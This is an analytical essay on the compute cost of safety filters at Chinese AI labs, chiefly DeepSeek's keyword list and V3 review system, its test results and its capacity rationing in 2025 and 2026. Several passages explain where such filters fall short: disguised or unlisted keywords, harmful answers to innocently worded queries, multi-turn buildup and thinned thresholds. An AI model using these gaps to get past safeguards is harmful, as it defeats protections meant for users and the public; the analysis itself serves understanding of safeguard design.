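# Safeguard classifiers at Chinese AI labs when serving capacity is short

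## How safeguard classifiers use serving capacity

A safeguard classifier is a program that labels users' requests to an AI service, or the service's answers, as safe or unsafe while the service is in use. The service then blocks anything labelled unsafe. Companies that offer chatbots commonly run several of these classifiers alongside the main model, the large language model that writes the answers. Many classifiers are also language models and need the same specialised chips as the main model. A lab's serving capacity consists of the chips it sets aside for answering users rather than training new models, so any capacity the classifiers use is unavailable for writing answers.

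The capacity that safeguard classifiers use matters most to labs with too few chips. DeepSeek, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi chatbot, are Chinese labs that have at times had to limit who could use their services, or how much. Chinese rules also require them to filter. How tempted a lab is to cut back on filters depends on how much capacity they use, which depends a good deal on where they run between the question and the answer.

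### The path of a request

In a chat app, an input filter can check each message before the main model starts on it. If the filter flags the message, the service sends back a stock refusal and the main model never runs. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at Uber, describes a similar arrangement for the company's customer-facing assistants. The input check must finish before the assistant begins work, and a second check must finish before the customer sees the answer.

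Otherwise the main model reads the message. It processes text as tokens, each about as long as a short word or part of a word, and it can process all the tokens of a message at once. According to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026), the chip's arithmetic speed usually limits this stage. While reading, the model also stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache, which it uses throughout writing. The cache grows with the length of the conversation.

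Writing is slower per token because each new token depends on the ones before it, so the model has to produce them one at a time. For each token, the chip must fetch the model's weights (the numbers set in training) from memory, use them once, and then fetch them again for the next token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, notes that this leaves the arithmetic units idle. According to *FengHuang* (2025), a proposal for a new memory system, writing in Alibaba's Qwen3 model moves roughly 100 times as much data per arithmetic operation as reading does. Operators reduce the problem by serving many users together, so that one fetch of the weights serves the whole batch. But each conversation has its own key-value cache, which the chip has to fetch separately however large the batch is.

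The output filter comes last. It can check the finished answer, or check the text while the main model is still writing it, which is known as streaming moderation. If the text fails the check, the service holds back the rest or withdraws any words already on the user's screen.

### Delay and computation

A filter that is itself a language model goes through the same two stages as the main model, but it reads a whole message or answer and then writes a verdict of perhaps a few words. Nearly all its work is therefore reading, which uses less serving capacity per token than writing. However, its weights take up chip memory that could otherwise hold customers' conversations.

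Safeguard classifiers can also delay answers, and the delay does not always rise with the serving capacity they use. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, estimates the delay for an average answer of 160 tokens, split into 16 sentence-like pieces. Its filter takes 36 milliseconds per check. A single check at the end adds only 36 milliseconds, but the user must either wait for the entire answer or read unchecked text. Pausing the main model to check every piece adds 576 milliseconds. The paper recommends letting the main model write the next piece while the filter checks the previous one, with a buffer holding each piece until its check is done. This adds only 36 milliseconds, at least up to a writing speed of 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the checks don't quite keep pace and the delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds.

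Smaller filters are quicker still. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) reports that a filter with one billion parameters (weights) took 3.7 milliseconds per decision. In the same tests, that was under 4% of the time a model with 70 billion parameters took to write one token, and 37.5% of the time a model with eight billion took.

Overlapping the work in this way hides the delay but doesn't reduce the amount of computation, and frequent checks increase it. A filter that started over at each of the 16 pieces would read 10 tokens of the answer, then 20, then 30, and so on, for 1,360 in total, compared with 160 for one final check. It can avoid most of the repetition by keeping its earlier intermediate results, but these take up memory. The estimate from Yu and colleagues also comes from a simulation in which every check takes the filter's average time. On a crowded server, a check may have to queue,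 so the delay would probably be worst when the lab is short of chips.

Streaming moderation saves some work on harmful answers because the main model can stop early. Yu and colleagues found that their filter had to read about 5% to 27% of an unsafe answer before flagging it, depending on the test set, and saved the main model from generating 64 to 451 tokens on average. I don't expect it to save much in ordinary traffic, where most answers are harmless and the filter has to read them to the end.

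### Kinds of filter, from cheap to costly

A keyword list is the filter that needs the least computing power. An ordinary processor compares the text with a list of banned terms, without using the AI chips. Pal and colleagues say that fixed rules of this sort behave predictably but often miss new attacks and attacks that depend on context.

An activation probe is a very small classifier that takes as input the main model's internal state, a long row of numbers that the model computes for every token it processes. It needs no second model. The simplest probe in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) has 5,377 parameters, while a main model has billions. It scored 86.9 out of 100 on F1, which combines how much unsafe content a classifier catches with how often its alarms are right. A probe with 1.4 million parameters scored 88.2. Both did better than the separate language models that the paper used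 for comparison, but the paper calls these experiments preliminary, and the larger comparison models, such as GPT-4o mini, are now old.

A probe's arithmetic adds almost no overhead, but reading a running model's internal states and acting on them adds more. *ADTGuard* (2026) describes a more elaborate safeguard that also uses internal states, and reports that it added about 2.3 milliseconds per generated token on Nvidia A800 chips, or about 2.3 seconds over a 1,000-token answer. Each probe is also specific to one model, so a lab has to train new probes whenever it replaces its main model.

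A guard model is a separate language model, usually much smaller than the main model whose text it checks. It needs only the text, so it can be used with any main model. The computation it needs depends largely on its active parameters, the weights it uses for each token. The SentGuard filter has four billion parameters in total. Uber's guard has about 30 billion, of which only about three billion are active, so it needs as much memory as a fairly large model but only as much computation as a small one.

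The option that uses the most serving capacity is to have a large general-purpose model review the text against a written policy. This is easy to set up, but running it on every message takes a lot of capacity, and it isn't necessarily more accurate than a small filter. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the small filter SentGuard had an average F1 score of 88.7, compared with 86.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 78.7 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The comparison somewhat favours SentGuard, because the large models had no special training for the task and one of the five test sets was created by Yu and colleagues. Even so, the results give little support for sending every message to a large model.

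Labs can combine these types in a cascade, in which a check that uses little compute covers all traffic and passes only suspicious messages to a check that uses more. If the first check uses *a* units of compute per message, the second uses *b*, and a fraction *p* of messages goes on to the second, the average is *a* + *pb* units per message. With a probe at 1 unit, a reviewer at 100 and 2% of messages passed on, the average is 3 units, compared with 100 if the reviewer checked every message. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tried pairing probes with language models in this way. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites later work in which a cascade kept most of the language model's accuracy and used little more compute than the probe alone.

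### Refusals trained into the main model

Developers also train the main model to decline harmful requests, a protection that is easy to confuse with filters. The model generates a refusal with the same weights and by the same process as any other answer, so refusing requires no second program and almost no extra computation at run time. Because refusals tend to be short, they may well use fewer tokens than full replies.

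DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. The download includes the model's trained refusals, although a determined user can train them away, while the filters stay on the lab's servers. A shortage of serving capacity gives a lab no reason to remove the refusals, because doing so would free no chips. The lab may be tempted to cut the filters instead, which exist because carefully worded prompts can get past the refusals.

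### Why Chinese labs are short of chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced Nvidia chips to China since 2022. Chinese firms turned to renting computing power in data centres abroad. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports an analyst's estimate that these data centres now supply roughly 30% of the firms' computing power. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence for such rentals when the computing power is significant.

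Chips made in China do not make up the shortfall. SMIC, the country's top chipmaker, is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips, as Kok and colleagues also report. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the gap between Nvidia and Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory at 73-fold in 2026. This memory feeds weights to the processor, and it is both the scarcest component and the one that generating text depends on most. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) guessed in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* that Chinese labs use domestic chips fairly often to answer users but rarely for the main training of large models.

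Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026, based on customs records, that 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. The Chinese figure includes chips made in China but excludes capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad, because the estimate counts chips by location.

Demand has meanwhile jumped because of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by calling a model repeatedly. The best public figure is for the American company OpenAI. Traffic through its API, the interface developers' software uses to call its models, rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion by the end of March 2026, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*.

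Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after a visit to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, calls China's scarcity of computing power "a managed condition rather than a crisis", since the labs have reorganised their work around it. Even if that is right about the labs, their users may still go short. Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026) reported that in November 2026 DeepSeek gave insufficient computing power as the reason for new limits on long chats and files in its app.

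### Dropping and thinning

In an interview for Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, the policy researcher Lennart Heim says a lab without enough chips can limit use, make smaller models the default or raise prices. He also mentions reports that around 60% of AI companies' computing power goes to research and development, which suggests that a lab could move chips from there to serving its users, though this would hold back its next model somewhat.

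A lab could also take the chips from its safeguards, by dropping or thinning them. Dropping a safeguard means switching it off for some or all traffic. Thinning it means keeping a weaker version that uses less compute, for example by installing a smaller guard model or checking fewer messages. In a cascade, a lab can thin the protection by raising the level of suspicion at which a message goes on to the second stage. An outsider who sends test prompts has a fair chance of noticing that a filter is gone, but would find a changed threshold much harder to detect.

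Thinning a filter can block more legitimate requests without letting more attacks through. Pal and colleagues tested a guard with a tenth of the weights of the one they chose. It let through 11% of a general set of attacks, against 15% for the larger guard, but approved only 49% of customers' most frequent legitimate requests, while the larger guard approved all of them. It also saved little time, taking 81 milliseconds per check instead of 95, because both guards have about three billion active parameters. Uber's filter has to judge whether a request is on topic as well as whether it is safe, so the figures may not carry over to a general chatbot. They do show that thinning a filter can make the service worse for customers, so a lab short of chips may not be able to protect its service by cutting the filter.

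## DeepSeek's keyword filter and model review

DeepSeek described its filter in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), a Nature paper on R1, a reasoning model that writes out a chain of thought before it answers. The company calls the filter a "risk control system" and says that its official services use it. DeepSeek may have included the description partly because of the journal's referees. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the company added details about the model's safety in response to their comments.

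DeepSeek's system checks content in two stages, first with a keyword list, which takes the least compute of any kind of filter, and then with a review by a large general-purpose model, which takes the most.

### How the system works

After R1 answers each query, the service checks the query against a fixed list of keywords, which DeepSeek says covers terms common in "ethical and safety scenarios". The company did not publish the list or say how long it is. If the query contains none of the keywords, the answer stays. Otherwise, the service inserts the query and answer into a prepared review prompt and sends it to another DeepSeek model, V3. The service then withdraws the exchange or leaves it in place, depending on V3's verdict.

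DeepSeek published the review prompt, which gives V3 the role of a content safety manager and sets out eleven standards for the answer to meet. The first warns that users may have tricked the model, for instance through role-play, and treats unsafe content as a violation even if the answer includes a disclaimer. The second requires answers to comply with local policies, laws and regulations. The rest cover topics such as discrimination, insults, advice on crime, self-harm, ways around network restrictions, private data and unfounded medical or legal advice. Some go well beyond what most people would call safety. For example, it is a violation for the assistant to predict an earthquake or a stock market crash within the next six months, or to promise to phone the user.

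V3 must first write an analysis of the answer and then list the numbers of any standards the answer breaks, or -1 if it breaks none. The analysis may make the verdict more accurate, but it also requires V3 to write more than the few words a typical guard model produces.

DeepSeek says only that it chose V3 to balance effectiveness and efficiency. V3 and R1 share the same base, with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. A token therefore takes about as much computation in either model, but R1 would write a long chain of thought before every verdict. DeepSeek was also serving V3 to customers, so the reviews could presumably run on servers that already held its weights.

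A small guard model would have needed far less computation, but DeepSeek's researchers had some reason to distrust small models as judges. When they used the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 to grade answers to HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, the results were unreliable, and they switched to OpenAI's GPT-4o. However, Llama 2 was already old, and SentGuard, which is smaller, has since done better at filtering than two large general-purpose models.

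### What the design saves and gives up

A cascade uses an average of *a* + *pb* compute per exchange. DeepSeek's keyword list makes *a*, the compute for the first check, almost zero. The rest is *pb*, the fraction of exchanges containing a listed word multiplied by the compute for one V3 review, so DeepSeek saves more compute when fewer exchanges match.

However, each review takes a lot of computation. The published English prompt runs to roughly 700 words, so for a short question and answer, V3 would process more instruction text than conversation. DeepSeek could avoid much of the repeated work because the prompt is always the same and comes before the user's text. A server can store its intermediate results for the instructions and start processing at the question. DeepSeek already offers this kind of reuse to developers, and its documentation page *Chat Completions API* describes a count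 of the prompt tokens that each request takes from a cache. DeepSeek doesn't say whether the filter also reuses stored results.

DeepSeek's keyword list can be broad because a match only leads to a review by V3, which can pass the answer if it is harmless. A service that blocked every query containing a listed word would turn away a novelist asking about poisons or a student writing about drug policy. Ordinary users don't wait for the check, since it starts after they have their answer.

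The keyword filter saves computing capacity but misses some harmful exchanges. The service checks only the query against the list, and V3 never reviews the exchange if the query has no listed word. An innocently worded question can therefore produce a harmful answer that goes unreviewed. Users can also disguise a listed word. DeepSeek evidently expected this, because its user agreement from the chat service's alpha test forbids garbled characters and the use of variants to get around its detection.

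The filter and the review probably also miss some conversations that build up to a harmful request over several turns. The keyword list applies to one query at a time, and the review prompt has one slot for the user's question and one for the model's response. DeepSeek may paste earlier turns into those slots, but it doesn't say so.

V3 also reviews the response only after R1 has written its chain of thought and its answer, so that computation is wasted if the service withdraws the result. An input filter could have stopped the request before R1 started, and streaming moderation could have cut the answer short, but DeepSeek's system does neither. Every review also adds to the load on the chips.

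Users may have read an answer before it is deleted. Fortune (2025) reported in late January that R1, in DeepSeek's app and on its website, would start writing an account of the Tiananmen Square massacre, then delete it and offer to talk about something else. DW reporters received an answer about Taiwan's status that disappeared seconds after the model generated it. Neither outlet could see which program removed the text, but the behaviour fits the system DeepSeek later described.

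A lab short of chips could easily save computing capacity by shortening its keyword list. Each word DeepSeek removed would reduce the number of reviews, and outsiders would notice only if their test prompts happened to depend on that word. Some words probably trigger many reviews but few withdrawals, so DeepSeek could remove those with little loss of safety. A larger cut would weaken the filter without visibly changing the service.

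### What DeepSeek's tests found

DeepSeek tested R1 and V3 with and without the risk control system. Its researchers wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of risk, which they grouped under discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics. They translated the questions into English, for a total of 1,120. GPT-4o sorted the replies into three classes. A reply was unsafe if it failed to meet ethical and safety standards, and safe if it dealt with the question and gave suitable warnings. All other replies counted as refusals, whether the model wrote them or the filter inserted them. DeepSeek compared a sample of these judgements with human ones, and more than 95% agreed.

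The table gives the results as percentages of all replies. The share of safe answers is 100% minus the shares of unsafe answers and refusals.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 without the filter | 25.2 | 5.6 | 69.2 |
| R1 with the filter | 8.5 | 27.3 | 64.2 |
| V3 without the filter | 17.6 | 8.1 | 74.3 |
| V3 with the filter | 5.3 | 25.4 | 69.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 85.7 |
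| OpenAI o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 40.6 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 17.1 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8 | 5.4 | 80.8 |

The filter removed about two-thirds of R1's unsafe answers and 70% of V3's, but it also removed some safe ones. R1's refusals rose by 21.7 percentage points while its unsafe answers fell by only 16.7, so its safe answers fell by 5 points, or about 56 questions. V3's safe answers also fell by 5 points. If the models' own replies were the same with and without the filter, at least a quarter or so of the new refusals replaced an answer that GPT-4o would have accepted. All of these questions were about risky subjects, so the filter would presumably withdraw a much smaller share of everyday conversations, though DeepSeek published no figure for those.

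The filter worked best on crime, where R1's unsafe answers fell from 28.9% to 6.6%. They fell by only about half for discrimination, from 19.7% to 9.1%. The keyword list may explain the difference, since a list can include terms for drugs, weapons and hacking, while people often express prejudice in everyday words. But V3 may instead have approved unsafe answers about discrimination more often. DeepSeek didn't report how many of the remaining unsafe answers contained no listed keyword and how many V3 had reviewed and approved.

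R1 gave a larger share of unsafe answers than any other model in the comparison when it ran without the filter, but with the filter only V3, using the same filter, did better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to R1's filtered result while refusing far fewer questions, although the figures for other companies' models include any filters those companies run. Even so, a lab might get much of the filter's benefit by training its main model better, which would take almost no serving capacity.

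The filter improved safety scores much more on HarmBench, raising R1's from 35.0% to 89.3% and V3's from 67.0% to 96.0%. DeepSeek attributes R1's low unfiltered score to requests that involve copyright, such as asking for the lyrics of a well-known song. None of the eleven standards mentions copyright, though the one on local law could cover it. R1's visible reasoning also lowered its unfiltered score, which rose to 58.0% when the graders looked only at the final answer. HarmBench favors any filter because DeepSeek counted automatic refusals as safe responses, so needless refusals did not lower the score.

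DeepSeek then extended its own questions to 50 languages, for a total of 9,330. A safe answer earned five points, a refusal four and an unsafe answer none. With the filter, R1's score rose from 74.2% to 85.9% of the possible points, and V3's from 75.3% to 86.5%. This scoring also favors filters, because withdrawing an unsafe answer gains four points and withdrawing a safe one loses only one. A service that refused every question would score 80%, more than either model scored without the filter.

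The filter seems to have worked about as well in other languages as in Chinese and English. Under the same scoring rule, R1 scores about 74% in Chinese and English without the filter and 86% with it, almost identical to its scores across 50 languages. This is surprising for a system that starts with a keyword list. In Amharic, for example, R1's score rose from 73.2% to 87.0%, which would be hard to achieve with a list of only Chinese and English words. The list may contain words in dozens of languages, or the service may translate queries before matching them. Alternatively, the testers may have skipped the list and had V3 review every exchange, in which case the results would overstate what the live service catches. DeepSeek gives no sign of this, but it doesn't explain how the matching worked.

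The filter made a larger difference still when DeepSeek wrapped its questions in wording meant to trick the model.

Much of the service's safety therefore depended on the filter. For direct questions like those in the Chinese and English test, switching it off would have roughly tripled the share of unsafe answers that reached users. People who download R1 and run it themselves do so without the filter, and DeepSeek advises developers who build services on R1 to add a similar system.

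### What DeepSeek left out

DeepSeek ran these tests itself and wrote both the keyword list and most of the test questions, so the list may match those questions more often than it would match requests from someone trying to avoid it. An essay on Springer Nature's community site, *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*, calls the safety evaluation very thorough but objects that all of it was "static testing", whereas real attackers look for new ways in. This matters a lot for a keyword list because an attacker who finds one unlisted phrasing can keep using it.

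DeepSeek also didn't disclose how much computation the filter uses or what share of traffic it flags, so any estimate of the running cost has to assume both. Its other disclosures don't supply either figure. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that scores AI developers on what they disclose, found no figures for how many queries DeepSeek receives or how often it enforces its usage rules. The centre also gave DeepSeek no credit for disclosing protections against attacks in its own products, which seems harsh, since the Nature supplement describes one. DeepSeek mentions "internal risk management systems" in the general explanation of its models on its website but doesn't describe them.

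DeepSeek did not say when it began using the system. The version with V3 as reviewer can't be older than V3, which came out in December 2024. DeepSeek may have had a filter earlier, because the alpha-test agreement reserves the right to review inputs and outputs and to set up "risk filtering mechanisms". The deletions Fortune saw suggest that DeepSeek was already withdrawing answers about a week after R1's release on 20 January 2025.

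In February and March 2025, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) sent 646 prompts to R1 through DeepSeek's API for *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. Nearly all the prompts were in Chinese, and they covered topics that had been censored in China. The API rejected four with the error message "Content Exists Risk" and returned empty replies to eight more. All 20 comparison prompts on less sensitive topics went through. The rejected prompts produced no chain of thought, which suggests that a filter stopped them before R1 began. The system in the Nature supplement acts only after the model has answered, so DeepSeek probably had a separate input filter on the API or arranged its checks differently there.

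Even on these topics, only 1.9% of prompts were blocked outright. Qiu and colleagues found another 72 cases in which R1's reasoning dealt with the topic but its final answer contained none of the prompt's key terms. R1's training could produce that pattern without a filter, so the audit is better evidence that DeepSeek was filtering its API than of how much content the filter suppressed.

DeepSeek's API still had a content filter in autumn 2026. In documentation whose sample responses date from late October, DeepSeek listed filtering and a shortage of computing resources among the reasons an answer may stop early. It did not explain how the filter worked or whether it stayed at full strength during shortages. By then the API had replaced V3 and R1 with V4 Pro and a model called Flash, and DeepSeek had not said which model, if any, now did the reviewing.

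## DeepSeek's shortages of early 2025 and November 2026

DeepSeek has twice openly rationed its service because it lacked serving capacity. In February 2025 it stopped selling credit to developers who used its API, while the free chat app stayed open. In November 2026 it limited the free app but not paying developers. The company didn't mention its filters on either occasion. The evidence about the filters comes mostly from reporters who tried sensitive questions in the app and from DeepSeek's instructions to developers.

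### Developers lose their top-ups in 2025

A week after R1's release in January 2025, Fortune reported that DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded in Apple's App Store. DeepSeek limited new sign-ups on 27 January, but it blamed large-scale malicious attacks, not a lack of servers, so this first limit may not have been rationing.

DeepSeek's next limit was certainly due to a shortage of capacity. On 6 February 2025 it stopped developers from topping up their prepaid balances for API use. Reuters' *DeepSeek temporarily suspends API service top-ups* reports that DeepSeek cited limited server resources on its website, and that heavy traffic had been causing server trouble for two weeks. Engadget's *DeepSeek limits model access due to overwhelming server demand* quotes DeepSeek's notice, which said the company wanted to avoid disrupting customers' operations and that they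 could still spend their existing balances. Ning (2025), in *DeepSeek Halts API Service as Chinese Developer of Hit Chatbot Runs Out*, found the top-up button grey and unresponsive.

Halting top-ups cuts traffic slowly. Developers could carry on until their balances ran out, but new customers couldn't start. DeepSeek didn't explain why it turned away people who wanted to pay while it went on serving people who paid nothing.

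DeepSeek raised the price of its chat model on 8 February, to $0.27 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens. Ning describes the old price as a discount that ran until midnight that day, so DeepSeek had probably planned the rise before R1 became popular, not in response to the shortage.

DeepSeek resumed top-ups on about 25 February, after a halt of nearly three weeks. The Japan Times reported that a DeepSeek representative warned in a verified company group chat on WeChat that server resources would remain constrained during the daytime.

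### Demand outgrows supply in 2026

DeepSeek first restricted its free service in May 2026. It limited how often free users could repeat a request within a short period and stopped them from uploading files in the app's expert mode, according to *DeepSeek成立以来首次限制免费用户* (2026), a newspaper report carried by the Chinese financial portal 东方财富网. The report describes these changes mainly as a way to stop heavy users from running automated programs through the free app to avoid paying for the API.

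Demand then rose quickly. DeepSeek launched V4.1 Flash, a model for everyday use, on 10 September. On OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models, V4.1 Flash handled 15.8 trillion tokens in the week of 14 September. In the week of 9 November it handled 59.2 trillion, the most of any model on the platform. The figures come from *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了* (2026), a report by the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经). OpenRouter carries only part of DeepSeek's traffic, so the total may not have grown almost fourfold too, but it clearly rose.

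DeepSeek's status page also recorded ten faults between the start of October and 15 November, according to 南方都市报's *因算力不足DeepSeek限定对话额度，近期故障了10次* (2026). Other outlets counted five or eight, perhaps because some faults affected only the search tool. Most lasted minutes, but the worst, on 15 October, lasted more than four hours and affected the app, the website and the API at once. DeepSeek afterwards gave API customers free credit and promised to prevent a repeat. Some analysts blamed a lack of computing power, but DeepSeek's promise, as 南方都市报 quotes it, gives no cause.

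DeepSeek does not seem to be short of money. It reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan in October, and investors expect it to spend most of that on computing infrastructure. 第一财经 reported that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July that the team knew how to train its models but was held back by a lack of computing power.

### The limits of November 2026

On Sunday 15 November, users of the app and website began to encounter new limits. DeepSeek made no general announcement, but it explained some of the limits in notices inside the app. Others are known only from users' posts. The table distinguishes between the two.

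| Limit | DeepSeek's notices in the app | What users reported |
|---|---|---|
| Old conversations | Too little computing power to continue long conversations after 72 hours without activity, or after seven days in other versions of the notice | They could still read the old messages but not send new ones |
| Long files | Too little computing power to read beyond the first 20 pages or 10,000 tokens | No further details |
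| Daily use | Quota reached because the servers are busy | Some reached the quota in under two hours |
| Single messages | No notice quoted in the press | A cap of about 40,000 characters |

Caixin quoted the 72-hour notice and the one about files. TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026) described the seven-day version and the cap on messages. DeepSeek may have been testing different limits on different users or adjusting them as traffic changed. It published no rules that would explain the differences and gave no date for lifting the limits, as Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) noted.

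Developers pay for each token they use through DeepSeek's API, and the API reference still allowed them to request an answer of up to 393,216 tokens. The latest report on the limits is from 20 November, when the technology outlet 差评 wrote in *没收过钱的DeepSeek，限个流就成罪人了？* (2026) that they remained in force in the free app and website but did not affect the paid API.

DeepSeek may also have had a commercial motive, since lower limits would give users a reason to pay for higher ones. A developer had earlier found code for managing quotas on its website, along with references to a "coding plan", which some observers took as a sign that paid subscriptions were coming. But a shortage explains the timing better, because DeepSeek had nothing to sell in the app even though many users said they would happily pay.

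### Why old conversations are costly

The likely reason for limiting idle conversations is the key-value cache, which lets a model continue a conversation without rereading it at every turn. DeepSeek keeps a copy of this cache on disk, and 差评 reports that it deletes the copy after a few hours to a few days. If the user returns after that, the model has to reread the whole conversation before it can answer. The outlet estimates that typing "hello" into a conversation of 200,000 characters after a week away puts as much load on the servers as 15 to 40 or more ordinary turns in the same conversation.

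南方都市报 cites a different analysis, in which DeepSeek closed idle conversations because their caches were filling the chips' own memory. That explanation fits less well with a limit of several days. If DeepSeek deletes idle caches after about that long anyway, a conversation left for a week takes up none of that memory, and it takes a lot of computation only when someone revives it.

A rough comparison with the filter shows how much capacity such limits can free. If two Chinese characters make about one token, reviving that 200,000-character conversation means reading 100,000 tokens. In the system DeepSeek described in its Nature paper, V3 would read perhaps 1,500 tokens to review a short exchange, mostly the standing instructions. One revived conversation takes about as much reading as 65 reviews. The reviewer also has to write its analysis, which uses more capacity per token than reading,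 and DeepSeek now runs different models, so the real ratio could be much lower. Even so, DeepSeek could free a lot of capacity by turning away a small number of heavy users, without changing the filter.

Yicai Global quoted an industry insider as saying that DeepSeek might have to make trade-offs among model training, the paid API and free chat. The insider didn't mention safeguards. Some of the limits would also reduce the load on a filter, since a cap on message length limits how much text the filter has to process per message.

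### The app's filter during the first shortage

Several news organisations tested DeepSeek's chatbot on sensitive topics in late January and early February 2025, during the server trouble that Reuters described. They were investigating censorship rather than serving capacity, but their tests show that a filter was running.

The earliest report, published by Fortune on 27 January, described the deleted answer about Tiananmen Square. The next day, PetaPixel's *DeepSeek AI Refuses to Answer Questions About Tiananmen Square ‘Tank Man’ Photo* (2025) described a similar test, in which a reporter asked which famous picture shows a man with grocery bags in front of tanks. The app named the photograph and began to give the date and place, then stopped and displayed "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else."

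Radio Free Asia's *How does DeepSeek answer sensitive questions about China?* (2025) reported the same line on 31 January, as the reply to a question in English about whether Xi Jinping was a dictator. Global Voices' *‘Let’s talk about something else’* (2025) reported it on 5 February, the day before DeepSeek halted top-ups, as the reply to a question about the 1989 protests. An immediate refusal is weaker evidence of a filter than an answer that disappears, because R1 could have learned to refuse in training. But the wording matches the line that replaced the deleted answers, so a filter is the more likely source.

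Server overload probably doesn't explain the disappearing answers. A request that failed because of overload would probably have ended in an error or a message about busy servers, but these answers ended in a polite refusal on topics that Chinese censors are known to suppress. DeepSeek had evidently not switched off its filter altogether to save capacity.

It is harder to say whether the filter was checking everything, because two reports from the same period describe it working only some of the time. In NBC News' *On DeepSeek, you can watch AI navigate censorship in real time*, the app sometimes withdrew its answer to a question and sometimes answered the same question straight away. In Ars Technica's *The questions the Chinese government doesn’t want DeepSeek AI to answer*, reporters watched an answer disappear as soon as it was complete, then sent the same prompt in a new chat and received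 a full answer, which stayed.

A service that skipped some of its checks when the servers were busy would behave like this, but so would the full system that DeepSeek later described. Its keyword list always treats the same query the same way, but R1 writes a somewhat different answer each time, and V3 might approve one version and reject another, even if the two are very similar. A tester could distinguish these explanations by sending the same prompts many times at busy and quiet hours and comparing how often the answers disappeared. Neither outlet reported doing so, and a couple of repeated questions are too few to show a pattern.

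DeepSeek's published system checks an answer only after R1 has finished it, which fits the completed answer that disappeared in the Ars Technica test. But PetaPixel's answer broke off mid-sentence, and when Ars Technica asked about China's current leader, the error message appeared while R1 was still reasoning. The app therefore probably had a further check in January 2025 that ran while R1 was generating text. A simple match against banned words would be enough to cause these interruptions.

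DeepSeek may still have that further check and have left it out of the Nature paper. If DeepSeek removed the check and it was a word list, a chip shortage is a poor explanation, because removing a word list would free almost no computing capacity.

None of these dated tests of the app took place between 6 and 25 February, when DeepSeek was refusing top-ups. The API's filter was working at some point during Qiu and colleagues' audit in February and March, but those dates are too broad to place any rejection within the halt on top-ups.

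### How the app and the API differ

In early 2025, DeepSeek's app replaced blocked answers already on screen with a stock apology, while its API returned an error message or an empty reply. Tests of the app and the API used different questions, so they can't show which blocked more.

A 2025 version of the error code list (*错误码*) in DeepSeek's developer documentation has seven entries. They include codes for badly formatted requests, an empty balance and overloaded servers, but none for blocked content.

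Blocked content does appear elsewhere, among the reasons the API can give for ending an answer. An early version of DeepSeek's API reference, *Create Chat Completion*, already lists "content_filter". That version dates from before R1, when the company still offered a separate coding model. The current version adds a reason for a shortage of computing resources. DeepSeek evidently came to think that developers' software had to handle capacity shortages.

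The early entry doesn't prove that a filter was running at the time, because DeepSeek could have copied it from OpenAI's API reference. The wording is almost identical, and AI companies often copy OpenAI's format so that developers can switch providers without rewriting their software.

Much better evidence about the difference came on 13 November 2026, two days before DeepSeek limited free users. The company released API functions that let developers rebuild its whole app, including web search, file reading and voice. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开放“全家桶”应用API* (2026) lists a safety check among the app functions being added to the API. The app therefore had a safety check just before the rationing began, and the API had until then lacked at least part of it.

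DeepSeek's API reference describes two levels of checks. Developers have to request the high level, which turns on "basic risk control" and reviews the model's input and output. The low level consists of the default checks, which also apply when a developer chooses nothing. The reference doesn't explain what the default checks cover. According to *DeepSeek开放全家桶API 全面赋能开发者创新* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻), the API returns a refusal marker when the high level finds a risk, and the developer's software can then control what the user sees.

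The high level may descend from the "risk control system" in the Nature paper. The similar name suggests this, and so do the usage figures returned with each answer, in which DeepSeek counts the safety review's tokens among those the model generates. A keyword list generates no tokens, so a language model must be writing at least some of the reviews. The count can also be zero, which would fit a cascade that passes only suspicious exchanges to the model, although zero may just be the lowest value DeepSeek allows in the field.

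Developers presumably pay for the review, since it is included in the generated tokens and DeepSeek charges by the token. If so, DeepSeek has less financial reason to scale back the check on the API than in the free app, where it bears the whole cost, though it needs chips to run the check in both cases. Developers, however, have a financial reason to leave the check off, because each answer is then cheaper.

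DeepSeek requires developers who offer a service to the public to turn the check on and take on duties such as reviewing content and labelling AI output, 澎湃新闻 reports. Developers using the API for private work can leave it at the default. An outsider who tests the API without choosing a level is therefore testing the lighter checks, and can't assume that the app would give the same results.

### Rationing can move users to a lighter filter

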